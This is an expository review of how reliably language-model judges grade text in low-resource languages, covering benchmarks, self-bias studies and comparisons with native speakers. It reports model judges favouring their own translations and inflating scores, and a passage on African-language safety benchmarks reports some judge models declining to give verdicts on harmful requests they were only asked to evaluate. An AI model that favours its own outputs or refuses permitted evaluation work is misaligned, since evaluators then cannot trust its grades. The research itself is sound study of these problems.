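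A test with native speakers would help to separate the two, but neither MultiBLiMP nor M-GATE has one. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, did include native speakers in a test of understanding, which asked short questions in 12 languages, such as who had deceived whom in a sentence. People answered 94% to 98% of the questions correctly in every language, while GPT-4o ranged from 59% in Japanese to 94% in Spanish. Because people found the questions about equally easy in every language, we can attribute GPT-4o's differences to the model. They don't simply follow the amount of training data, since GPT-4o did better in Catalan (92%) than in English (82%). GPT-4o is now an old model, but the same design would suit a grammar test.

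Reasoning, which Chen and Jumelet switched off, had mixed effects in M-GATE. It improved translation in all 27 comparisons and raised GPT-5.5's grammar score from −0.07 to 0.18. But the accuracy of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 60% to 49%, and two Mistral models also got much worse. Burkert and colleagues confirmed that Grok's answers were wrong, not just unreadable.

The judgments also varied from run to run. When Burkert and colleagues ran a model three times at its default settings, its best and worst accuracy in a language typically differed by 22 points, about twice what random variation would produce with 100 sentences. Anyone using a model to check grammar should therefore run the check more than once.

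### From grammar to fluency

People who use a model to judge fluency usually want a grade for a single text, which is hard to get from probability. "Numerous minutiae remain unsettled" is correct, but a model may well give it a lower probability than the ungrammatical "Many details remains to be worked out", because its words are rarer. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because the two sentences are identical except for the words being tested. A low probability for a single Wolof paragraph could mean bad Wolof, or good Wolof about an unusual subject. Probability is more useful for choosing between two versions of the same sentence, such as a draft and an edited copy, and the base version of an open model is the safer choice for this.

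Asking a model for a grade avoids the problem of rare words, but models tend to accept what they are given, which inflates fluency scores. Gemini writes Rumantsch Grischun when asked for Sutsilvan, and it may also miss the same mistake in another system's text. Neither benchmark tests for this. MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, and Burkert and colleagues deliberately chose languages with one settled written standard. They left out Kurdish, for example, because it has two standards and two writing systems.

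A fluent answer can also be false. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers separately for accuracy, fluency and completeness, using a reference sheet.

| Language | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| Kazakh | 65.5% | 89.0% |
| Mongolian | 62.7% | 87.5% |

Beibitkhan calls this a fluency illusion, because accuracy falls further than fluency. The difference is only 2 points for Kazakh and 3 for Mongolian, which could easily be chance with 50 questions.

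Aya Expanse, Cohere's multilingual model, distorts these averages because it often answered in Kyrgyz when asked for Kazakh and wrote garbled Mongolian. Its three scores in Mongolian average 4.7%, so its fluency score there can't be above about 14%. The other seven models must have averaged at least 98% for fluency in Mongolian, with an accuracy of about 70%. Without Aya Expanse, the illusion is much stronger than it appears in the table.

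But no Mongolian speaker graded the fluency. The scale had only three steps, from 0 to 2, and a judge that accepts text by default would produce nearly the same figure for excellent Mongolian as for passable Mongolian. The accuracy scores are more trustworthy because the judge could compare each answer with the reference sheet, whereas for fluency it had to rely on its own Mongolian.

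## Testing model judges without native speakers

Researchers can learn something about a model judge even without native speakers to check its grades. They can show it pairs of answers where they already know which is better. They can show it the same answers in many languages and see whether its verdicts change. Or they can have several models grade their own and each other's answers and see whether each one favours its own.

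### Pairs with a known better answer

RewardBench is an English test in which each question has two answers. A judge scores a point when it prefers the better answer, so guessing gets 50%. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated the test into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed bad ones, along with items that depended on English concepts, which left about 2,900 items per language. In a sample of the final version, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 94% to 98% of the original preferences, so translation rarely changed which answer was better.

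The best judge in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5%, ranging only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Language models used as judges scored about 3 points lower on average in other languages than in English. Other types of judge, including reward models (trained to output a single score), scored more than 8 points lower. Judges did better in languages with more data, but the test covered no really small languages. It included Hebrew, Indonesian and Ukrainian, but no language from sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the gap also comes from the translations, since scores fell by another 1 to 3 points when Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker translation system.

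Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built most of *MM-Eval* from separate sources instead of translating a whole English test. The test has nearly 5,000 items in 18 languages, divided into five subsets.

| Subset | Languages | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | A correct solution to a maths problem, written by Qwen2.5-72B | An incorrect solution by the same model |
| Chat | 7 | The reply that people ranked higher | The reply they ranked lower |
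| Linguistics | 6 | The right answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | A wrong answer |
| Language hallucination | 7 | A GPT-4o reply that native speakers checked | The same reply with words from other languages inserted |
| Safety | 10 | A refusal of a harmful request | A harmful reply, machine-translated from English |

The twelve judges' total scores average 66.7%, though the paper's summary gives 68.9%. Son and colleagues count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, as Swahili and Basque do. Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on the linguistics questions and 18.4% lower on safety. The safety result is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 chose the refusal only 7.8% of the time, which reflects a preference for answers that comply and probably has little to do with language.

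On the reasoning subset, the judges did better in low-resource languages than in English. Son and colleagues think this is because Qwen's mistakes were convincing in languages it handled well and obvious in the others. The same effect could hide a weakness in the judges in any test with model-written wrong answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a limit on output length cut off one model's wrong answers in Turkish. The judges then appeared to treat Turkish differently from other languages, and the effect appeared again in a replication with a large sample. The researchers discovered the fault only when they read the Turkish texts.

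Judges in both benchmarks mostly read translations, or answers that a model wrote to translated questions. MM-Eval's chat subset includes conversations that people wrote in their own language, but it has no low-resource languages. Translated text tends to keep the word order, idioms and subject matter of the original, so a model may judge Swahili translated from English better than what Swahili speakers write to each other.

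The better answer is also usually better because of its content, not its language. A judge that understood Swahili but couldn't tell whether it was well written could still get most of the maths and safety items right. The language hallucination subset comes closer to testing judgement of the language itself, but a stray foreign word is easier to notice than a wrong verb ending. Gureja and colleagues also included pairs of translations that human translators had rated, though only for German and Chinese. When two translations from English were far apart in quality, GPT-4o picked the better one 95% of the time in German and 98% in Chinese, but when they were close, it did so only 61% and 80% of the time.

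Scores on both benchmarks have risen a lot since 2024. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.1% on M-RewardBench, against 90.3% on the English original, and 85.0% on MM-Eval. The paper's own judge, which has only 14 billion parameters and was trained on examples in 72 languages, did slightly better on both (89.2% and 86.1%). *CroCo* (2026) reports that Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also beats the 2024 judges on M-RewardBench. The gap between English and other languages has therefore nearly closed on M-RewardBench, but an average over 23 mostly well-resourced languages can't show whether it has closed in Wolof.

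### The same answers in many languages

A judge that accepts a correct answer in English should also accept the same answer in Telugu. Fu and Liu tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The answers came from five parallel datasets covering question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. Together the datasets span 25 languages, though none includes all of them.

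The paper's own figures give an average kappa between languages of 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5, both below the 0.3 it reports. Agreement with the English verdicts was highest for European languages such as Spanish and German, and fell as low as 0.002 for Telugu on mathematics. Larger versions of Qwen were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and Aya Expanse was no better than the other models despite its multilingual training. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades helped a little, raising kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32.

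A judge's consistency across languages is a poor measure of its accuracy. Suppose two judges each read the same 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, in Hausa and in Yoruba. The first approves every long answer and rejects every short one, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Its verdicts are identical in the two languages, so kappa is 1, but it is right only half the time. The second approves five wrong answers and rejects five right ones in each language, and never misjudges the same answer in both. It is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts match on only 80 answers, so kappa is 0.6.

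When two verdicts on the same answer differ, though, at least one must be wrong, so the second judge's 20 mismatches mean it made at least 20 mistakes across the two languages. A consistency test can prove that a judge makes errors and set a minimum number, but it can't show that a judge is good.

Kappa makes some of Fu and Liu's results look worse than they are and others look better. They couldn't easily get parallel wrong answers, so they used only the datasets' correct ones, and a perfect judge would have approved them all. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers in question answering but had a kappa of only 0.14, because about 96% of its verdicts matched between two languages and 95% would have matched by chance. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it approved only 65.6% of them and its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time. Since every answer was correct,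 the test can't show whether the judges would have caught a wrong one.

Fu and Liu propose taking a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya. They compare the vote with the worst of the three, which it beat in eight of ten comparisons, by as much as 0.25. In their figures, it beat the best of the three in only two of the ten. Voting is therefore useful mainly for people who don't know which judge to trust.

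Voting across languages is riskier. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on an even mix of right and wrong answers. They had it translate each item into several languages and judge every version, then took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose by about a point on four of six datasets but fell to the level of guessing on the other two, from 58.6% to 49.0% and from 67.0% to 50.4%. It worked better to show the judge its conflicting verdicts with the reasons for them and ask it to judge again, which raised accuracy on all six datasets by 1 to 6 points. Accuracy peaked after three rounds and then fell, while the verdicts kept getting more consistent through the fifth.

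#### Which way the scores move

MM-Eval has a sixth subset that tests whether a judge is harsher or more generous in a low-resource language, which kappa doesn't show. It has 50 reading tests in each of 122 languages. The good version of a test is a real passage with a matching question, and the bad one mixes up passages and questions from different tests. As the amount of data in a language fell, scores moved towards the middle of the scale, with good versions scoring lower and bad ones higher. One judge, Prometheus 2, gave a mixed-up test 1 out of 5 in English but gave the same test 5 in Amharic, praising how well the passage supported the question.

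Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found a more uniform shift. Eight judges scored the parallel texts from M-RewardBench and its English original. The language models' average scores varied by about half a point on a five-point scale across languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of the web was −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.55 to 1.28 points.

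Tests that use pairs can't detect a shift like this, because it moves both answers' scores together. Zhou and colleagues set a single cut-off score for all languages, as a company might when filtering harmful text. One reward model was fairly even across languages on pairs, preferring the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but 23% of English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones. Zhou and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to text they were less certain about, although that didn't fully explain the difference between languages. Faulty translations could also have affected the scores, because Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people, whereas Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate. But we would expect faulty translations to lower scores, and Zhou and colleagues found the opposite.

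The two findings may both hold. Current models handle Hindi and Hebrew fairly well, so a judge may still score good answers above bad ones while scoring both too high. In a language it handles very poorly, it may be unable to tell them apart, and both then get similar, middling scores. The second problem is worse, because a separate cut-off for each language can correct for inflated scores but can't separate good answers from bad ones when their scores are the same.

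Scores also vary with the prompt. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected about a million scores from four open judges in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For translations, the judges agreed moderately on which prompts led to higher scores in well-resourced languages (rank correlation 0.46) but hardly at all in the low-resource group (0.04). Reference translations mostly scored above 4.5, which left little room for prompts to make a consistent difference, but that was true in both groups.

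High agreement between different judges can be just as misleading. For the round-trip translations in M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues report that their model judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 0.67 for German. The judges compared two English texts, so they never read any Dzongkha. They gave identical scores more often for German (77%) than for Dzongkha (68%). Alpha is nevertheless higher for Dzongkha, probably because translations into it vary more in quality, which makes chance agreement less likely.

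### Models that grade their own work

The third design needs no parallel texts. In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language as a translation test. All three models translated every text, and each then graded the translations of its own texts. The models translated from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish into English, and also from English into Bemba and Aymara.

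Xu and colleagues turned the grades into ranks from 1 (best) to 3 and calculated

self-bias = average rank a model gives itself − average rank the other two give it

If Claude gives its own translations an average rank of 1.4 and the other models give them 2.0, its self-bias is −0.6. A negative number means the model favours itself. When the models both translated and judged in the four languages, 11 of the 12 results were negative. The exception was Gemini's result in Kurdish, which was almost exactly zero.

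This bias has two possible sources. A model may write texts that suit its own way of translating, and it may score its own translations too high. Xu and colleagues isolated the first by having an automatic metric, MetricX, do the grading, and the second by having the models grade translations of texts that people had written. The table gives averages for translation into English.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
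|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the test and graded | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the test and the bias from grading it add up. All three models were more biased when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the test. But only Claude was more biased when it did both than when it just graded, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 were less biased. The grading-only row uses different texts, so the rows can't simply be summed, and the evidence that the two biases combine is clear only for Claude.

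The models' poor command of the source languages explains much of the bias from writing the test. Gemini got stuck repeating the same phrases in 22% of its texts in Bemba and Aymara, and GPT-4.1 in 6%. All three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers, and each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts. A model may therefore translate its own odd Bemba more easily than the other models can. The models had also written a reference translation with each text, which may have led them to choose sentences they could translate. For Gemini's Bemba texts, MetricX's error score was 2.7 with this method and 8.5 when Gemini wrote only the Bemba. But each model's test still favoured that model after Xu and colleagues dropped the references.

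Self-bias was much weaker for translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, staying within 0.15 of zero in every case. The models wrote these tests in English, which they all write well and in similar ways, so no model's texts gave it much of an advantage. This can't explain why bias in grading was also weaker, because the graders worked with human-written texts in both directions. Bias in grading was between −0.30 and −0.44 for the three models when the translations were into English. When they were out of English, it was −0.11 for Gemini and slightly positive for the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that models are more sensitive to their own patterns in English. Or the models may be unable to tell one Bemba translation from another well enough to favour their own, in which case the low bias is a sign of weak judgement rather than fairness.

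In the Yoruba test with typing errors, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its own answers the highest marks for fluency. Because it was grading Yoruba, its situation was closer to the direction in which Xu and colleagues found little bias. Self-preference may therefore be a weaker explanation for its marks than it first seems, although the study tested only two languages in that direction and neither was Yoruba.

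Without native speakers, Xu and colleagues had to treat the average rank given by the other two models as the true rank. There are only three ranks, so a rival that favours itself pushes the others down. The average therefore probably underrates the model being tested and exaggerates its bias. This method also can't distinguish favouritism from cases where a model's translations really are better and its rivals rank them too low.

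Choosing more varied texts helped somewhat. Gemini's bias was −0.40 on the 50 most repetitive of the 200 texts and −0.25 on the 50 most varied, but Claude's only shrank from −0.69 to −0.60. Using judges that weren't among the models being ranked worked better. In a test with Bemba, all three judges ranked the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order, with little bias apart from one case. Their agreement makes the ranking more credible, but all three judges write poor Bemba and could miss the same errors.

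## Comparing model judges with native speakers

Only Bemba speakers could settle whether the three judges that agreed on a ranking were right, and researchers seldom ask native speakers. The 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* searched titles and abstracts by keyword in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research, as of November 2025. It found 650 papers on model judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate text. The search probably missed papers that name a language, such as Hausa, without calling it low-resource.

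Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check it at all.

Checking a model judge in only one language is weak evidence that it works in others. Mendonca and colleagues built a model to judge dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it only in English, where human ratings already existed. Boughorbel and Hawasly translated an English test into Arabic and had a model judge the Arabic answers, but their evidence that the judge was reliable came from the English version.

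Three of the eight papers with no check judged text in low-resource languages. One is the Yoruba test with typing errors. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages GPT-4o covers. The third had a model compare answers in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and treated its preferences as correct.

Few of the papers studied very small languages. Nineteen of the 33 include at least one language from classes 0 to 3 of the six-class scheme, but the number drops to 13 without class 3, which contains languages such as Indonesian and Thai. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan African languages covered, and no paper covers an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific. The range of judges was also narrow: 26 papers used a GPT model, and ten of those used only GPT models.

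### The first comparisons

Model judges became popular partly because GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time in a 2023 study in English. In 2024, two groups tested whether this held in other languages, using models that are now several generations old. Hada and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with people's in several languages. According to the survey, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the people disagreed with one another, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

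Watts and colleagues collected human judgments of answers to prompts that people had written in ten Indian languages. Model judges agreed with people less when grading answers directly, with some of the lowest agreement in Bengali and Odia. They also agreed with people less on answers that depended on cultural details. People agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

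### Native-sounding answers in 47 language varieties

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) first set out to get better human ratings. They wrote prompts in English, which native speakers translated and adapted to 47 language varieties, including several kinds of Spanish and Portuguese, and Hindi written in Latin letters. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 4 then wrote pairs of answers. At least three speakers from the relevant region graded each answer from 1 to 5 for one of four qualities: fluency, tone, fit with local ways of speaking, and accuracy about local matters. The raters had to pass a screening test and worked from written guidelines for each grade. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.84 overall and 0.82 for fluency.

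Eight model judges, ranging from the small open model Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, then graded about 1,770 of these pairs using the same guidelines. Whitehouse and colleagues turned each pair of grades into a win, a loss or a tie and counted how often the judge's outcome matched the people's. Guessing at random would match a third of the time.

When the judges graded one answer at a time, they agreed with people on 37% to 45% of the pairs. When they saw both answers together, they agreed on 50% to 59%. GPT-4.1 agreed most often, at 59.2%, but the much less capable Qwen3-4B was close behind at 57.1%. Written guidelines raised agreement by 2.5 points on average when the judges graded answers singly, and changed it by about one point when they compared two.

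Judges lose credit in this test when they make fewer distinctions than people do. If speakers give two answers a 4 and a 5 and the judge gives both a 4, the judge is off by only one point on one answer, but its tie counts as wrong. This may be one reason grading answers one at a time worked so badly. But most users of a model judge have only one text to grade, so the lower range is the relevant one for them.

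Whitehouse and colleagues also report results by language for a version of Qwen3-4B they had trained further as a judge. It matched people on 82% of the pairs in Turkish and 38% in Bangladeshi Bengali, and the ranking of the other varieties did not strictly follow how much data each had. But with about 38 pairs per variety, a score could easily be 15 points off by chance. Nearly all the languages are widely used, so the study provides little evidence about languages like Wolof.

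### Harmful requests in six African languages

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges in languages with less data, on a task where writing quality does not matter. They gave models requests for harmful help, such as how to forge exam results, in several African languages. A judge then labeled each reply as a refusal, "jailbroken" (the model gave the harmful help) or a "deflection" (the model did neither, usually because it misunderstood the request).

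To check the judges, Akinode and colleagues took the replies of five models to the same 50 prompts in six languages, 1,500 replies in all. Three native speakers per language labelled each reply without relying on the judge, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers left out replies on which all three speakers differed, which removed some of the most doubtful cases from the test. They paid each speaker $0.20 per reply, or about $900 in total.

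The table gives how often each judge agreed with the speakers. The second column gives the label that speakers used most in that language.

| Language | Speakers' commonest label | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Refused (62%) | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | Jailbroken (48%) | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | Jailbroken (42%) | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
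| Yoruba | Deflected (39%) | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | Deflected (51%) | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | Deflected (63%) | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable in languages with less data and in those with less commonly supported scripts. Amharic has about as much data as Hausa, but it is the only one of the six languages with a non-Latin script, and it did worst with all three judges.

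The Amharic result is worse than the raw percentages suggest. Labelling every Amharic reply "deflected" without reading it would have matched the speakers about 63% of the time, and none of the three judges beat that. In Yoruba the same approach would have matched only 39%, so GPT-4.1's 61% reflects real skill. Measured as a share of the distance between the best constant answer and perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 covered 47% in Swahili, 36% in Yoruba, 14% in Igbo and none in Amharic. Yoruba is therefore closer to Swahili than the raw percentages suggest, and Igbo and Amharic are much further behind.

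Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT-4.1 in every language except Swahili. The gap between the best and worst languages was 23 points for GPT-4.1 and about 13 for each of the other two. With some 250 replies per language, all to the same 50 prompts, differences of about five points could be chance. But in Yoruba and Igbo, Gemini 3.5 improved on GPT-4.1 by about 7 points and Claude Opus 5 by 8 to 9. Akinode and colleagues chose relatively well-resourced African languages because they needed qualified annotators, so the judges may do worse in languages with fewer resources.

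The judges also did better on some models' replies than on others'. GPT-4.1 agreed with speakers on 72% of GPT-5.2's replies but only 60% of GPT-4o's. By the speakers' count, GPT-5.2 refused about half the requests, and plain refusals are easy to recognise. GPT-4o refused only 22%, so the judge had to decide whether most of its replies were harmful or merely confused.

### When people only confirm the judge's verdict

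Two other studies report much higher agreement, but the people in them had a different task. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also studied harmful and harmless requests, in ten African languages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The judge gave each reply one label for safety and language quality (such as "high safety, low linguistic quality") and another for behaviour (such as an appropriate refusal or harmful assistance). In three of the languages, three reviewers each looked at 150 labelled replies, 50 of which all three saw, and said whether they agreed with the judge.

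| Language | Agreed on safety and quality | Agreed on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 95% | 92% |
| Swahili | 94% | 96% |
| Yoruba | 87% | 90% |

Reviewers here accepted at least 92% of the Amharic labels, while no judge in the other study agreed with Amharic speakers more than 63% of the time. A large part of the difference probably comes from showing the reviewers the label first. A person who would have called a reply "deflected" may accept the label "refused" if they see it first, because the two can be hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol may also be a much better judge of Amharic than the models that Akinode and colleagues tested, and the two studies used different replies and labels.

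Tired or trusting reviewers would push the figure up further. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, and reviewers carefully examine three labels in ten and accept the rest without checking. They will accept all the unexamined labels and 70% of the examined ones, so they will agree with the judge 91% of the time. This kind of agreement is therefore best read as an upper limit on the judge's accuracy. Azime and colleagues could have estimated the effect by mixing in some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers caught.

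The same judge also graded GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from its own family. Luna averaged 92% in the African languages, while the strongest model adapted to those languages averaged about 56%. Judges often favour their own output, so it would help to know whether reviewers accepted the judge's labels for Luna's replies as readily as its other labels, but the published acceptance rates combine all the models.

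GPT-5.6 Sol was chosen as the judge partly because it failed to give a verdict on only about one in a thousand harmful requests, both in English and in African languages. Many models block harmful text, even when their task is only to judge how another model handled it. Claude Fable 5 gave no verdict on 63% of the harmful requests in English and 71% of those in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave none on 5% in English and 36% in African languages. Dropping the missing verdicts would have left a smaller and presumably milder set of requests for the African languages than for English.

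*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to explain why models got mathematics questions wrong. For each wrong answer, GPT-5.4 chose one or more of three causes: misunderstanding the language, faulty logic or faulty arithmetic. Two annotators per language then reviewed Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on 248 questions and said whether they agreed with GPT-5.4. The percentages imply about 76 errors in Yoruba and 57 in Chinese.

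The paper's text reports agreement above 96% in every case, but its table has two lower figures for Yoruba, where the two annotators agreed with 92.11% and 90.67% of the verdicts on logic. They agreed with 96.05% and 100% of the verdicts on language, and with nearly 99% of those on arithmetic. In Chinese, agreement was never below 96%.

These annotators also saw the judge's verdict first. The task was also easy for the judge, GPT-5.4, because every question has a known numerical answer and the model being judged had explained its reasoning in English. GPT-5.4 needed some Yoruba to tell whether that model had misread a question, but never had to judge a Yoruba answer. The result supports using a strong model to sort errors in mathematics, but it is very weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can grade Yoruba.

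Some studies involve native speakers without testing the model judge. Belay and colleagues had speakers check 100 samples per language from the training and test data that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The speakers applied the same four criteria that GPT-5.2 used to grade the language tutors' replies. Their approval shows that the data were acceptable, but a reader could easily mistake it for a check on GPT-5.2's grades.

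### Three possible explanations

Agreement in these studies ranges from about half to almost complete. It might vary this much because the studies differ in whether the judge assesses content or language, whether it has a correct answer to compare with, and how well people agree with one another.

| Study | What the judge decided | Known answer? | What the speakers did | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
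| Whitehouse and colleagues | Which of two replies is better | No | Gave their own grades | 50–59% |
| Akinode and colleagues | Refused, jailbroken or deflected | No | Gave their own labels | 57–80% |
| Azime and colleagues | Safety, quality and behaviour | No | Accepted or rejected the judge's label | 87–96% |
| *MGSM-Pro* | Type of error in a mathematics answer | Yes | Accepted or rejected the judge's label | 91–100% |

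Whether models are judging content or language explains little about how well they agree with native speakers. In Amharic, judges did no better than a constant answer on harmful requests, where only the content matters. On Igbo culture, Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely with the annotator on language quality but hardly at all on one content criterion. Models are not consistently good at judging language either, since their scores for correctness in Bashkir correlated only weakly with those of speakers.

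Whitehouse and colleagues more usefully divide the results by the quality being judged. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and here weights the five grades equally, to measure how well Qwen3-4B reproduced people's exact grades. It scored 43 for tone, 33 for fit with local ways of speaking, 32 for fluency and 23 for accuracy about local matters. Every model they tested did worst on local accuracy. A model can judge tone mostly from the text itself, but it needs outside knowledge to judge whether an answer about a local holiday is right. Watts and colleagues' finding about cultural details fits this explanation.

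A known answer should help most with those questions, and the study that provided one had the highest agreement. But its annotators also saw the judge's verdicts first, and none of the four studies ran the same judge with and without an answer key. The closest evidence is the average gain of about 15 points across the 47 varieties when judges saw two replies together. The second reply isn't an answer key, but having something to compare with helped far more than the guidelines did. However, the survey cites evidence that judges sometimes ignore the reference they are given and rely on their own knowledge, and it advises against using references where the two are likely to conflict. Facts about small languages and the places where people speak them are a likely source of such conflicts.

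When native speakers disagree with each other, even a perfect judge can't match all their labels. Suppose three Yoruba speakers grade texts as good or bad, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so a perfect judge would match the majority on about 90% of the texts and any single speaker on 80%. Two speakers would match each other on 68%. A judge that matched one speaker on 72% would look poor against a target of 100%, but it would agree with that speaker more often than a second speaker would.

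This explains some of the early results, in which raters in the Indian languages agreed only moderately with one another. It can't explain the results in the 47 varieties, where speakers agreed well and the judges still matched them on at most 59% of the pairs. At the other extreme, the Kanuri linguists could not agree on which sentences sounded natural. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a study reports how well a judge agrees with people but not how well the people agree with one another.

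The column on what the speakers did separates the studies more cleanly than any of the three explanations. Agreement was between 50% and 80% when speakers gave their own verdicts first, and between 87% and 100% when they responded to the judge's. Four studies with different judges and tasks can't prove that the procedure caused the difference, but the pattern is a good reason not to compare the two kinds of figure.

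### Too lenient or too harsh

Model judges can be too lenient or too harsh compared with people, but most of the evidence is of leniency. GPT-4 gave generous scores in 2024, and the Igbo judge scored answers about twice as high as the annotator did on one criterion. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its grade for steered Moroccan Arabic, while the Moroccan annotators lowered theirs.

Whitehouse and colleagues measured leniency most directly. They trained Qwen3-4B to write answers that a judge would rate highly, then had speakers of ten higher-resource varieties compare its answers from before and after training. A different judge, which they had also trained on human grades, made the same comparison.

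| | Old version | New version | Gain | New version preferred | Old version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 70% | 10% |
| Speakers | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 | 56% | 35% |

The judge and the native speakers gave the old version almost the same average grade, but the judge scored the new version about half a point higher than the speakers did, which more than doubled the measured gain. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that model judges reward a caricature of native style, which people find less convincing. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores would not correct the error, because it differed between the two versions. Checking the judge on the old version alone would not have revealed the problem.

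In the tests with harmful requests, lenient judges count refusals that are not there. The labels from Akinode and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this error for four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-3.2). On the largest set of prompts, 343 requests written for African settings, GPT-4.1 counted refusals in 66% of the replies in Swahili, 57% in Igbo and 43% in Amharic. On the 50 prompts they labelled, native speakers counted refusals in 58% of the replies in Swahili, 20% in Igbo and about 15% in Amharic.

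The gap is more likely to come from GPT-4.1 often mislabelling confused replies as refusals than from harder prompts in the sample that people labelled. The prompts in that sample were different and may have been harder, but all six languages used the same 50, so difficulty would not obviously explain a gap of 8 points in Swahili and 37 in Igbo. Azime and colleagues had the same problem and told their judge to put such replies in a separate category, for answers that give no harmful help only because they are incoherent or off topic. Without that category, a model that can't understand Igbo can appear safe in that language.

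Uneven leniency can also change how models compare. Across the six languages and all the prompts, GPT-4.1 labelled 61% of GPT-4o's replies and 46% of Grok-3's as refusals, so GPT-4o appears clearly safer. The speakers counted 22% and 23% on their sample. Both the judge and the speakers put GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 well ahead of the other three models, so the judge detected the large differences, but the gap it found between GPT-4o and Grok-3 may not be real.

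There is less evidence that model judges are too harsh. In the reading tests across 122 languages, judges working in languages with little data were too harsh on sound passages and too lenient on faulty ones. The strongest models in M-GATE also flagged about 40% of the correct sentences as wrong, but linguists had picked those sentences because they fooled models. Both studies compared the judges with known answers, not with speakers' grades.

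A lenient judge misleads developers by approving Yoruba text that speakers would complain about. A harsh judge is more likely to reject good text in a variety it handles poorly, such as one with regional spellings, and its users may never notice because they never see the rejected text. If native speakers check only a sample of the text a judge approved, they will find the bad text it let through but not the good text it rejected.

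## Comparing model labels with human labels

Labelling usually starts from text that people have written, such as tweets, news stories or readers' comments. The model has to understand the text and then apply categories that somebody else defined, and it can make mistakes at either step.

### What a model loses when the language changes

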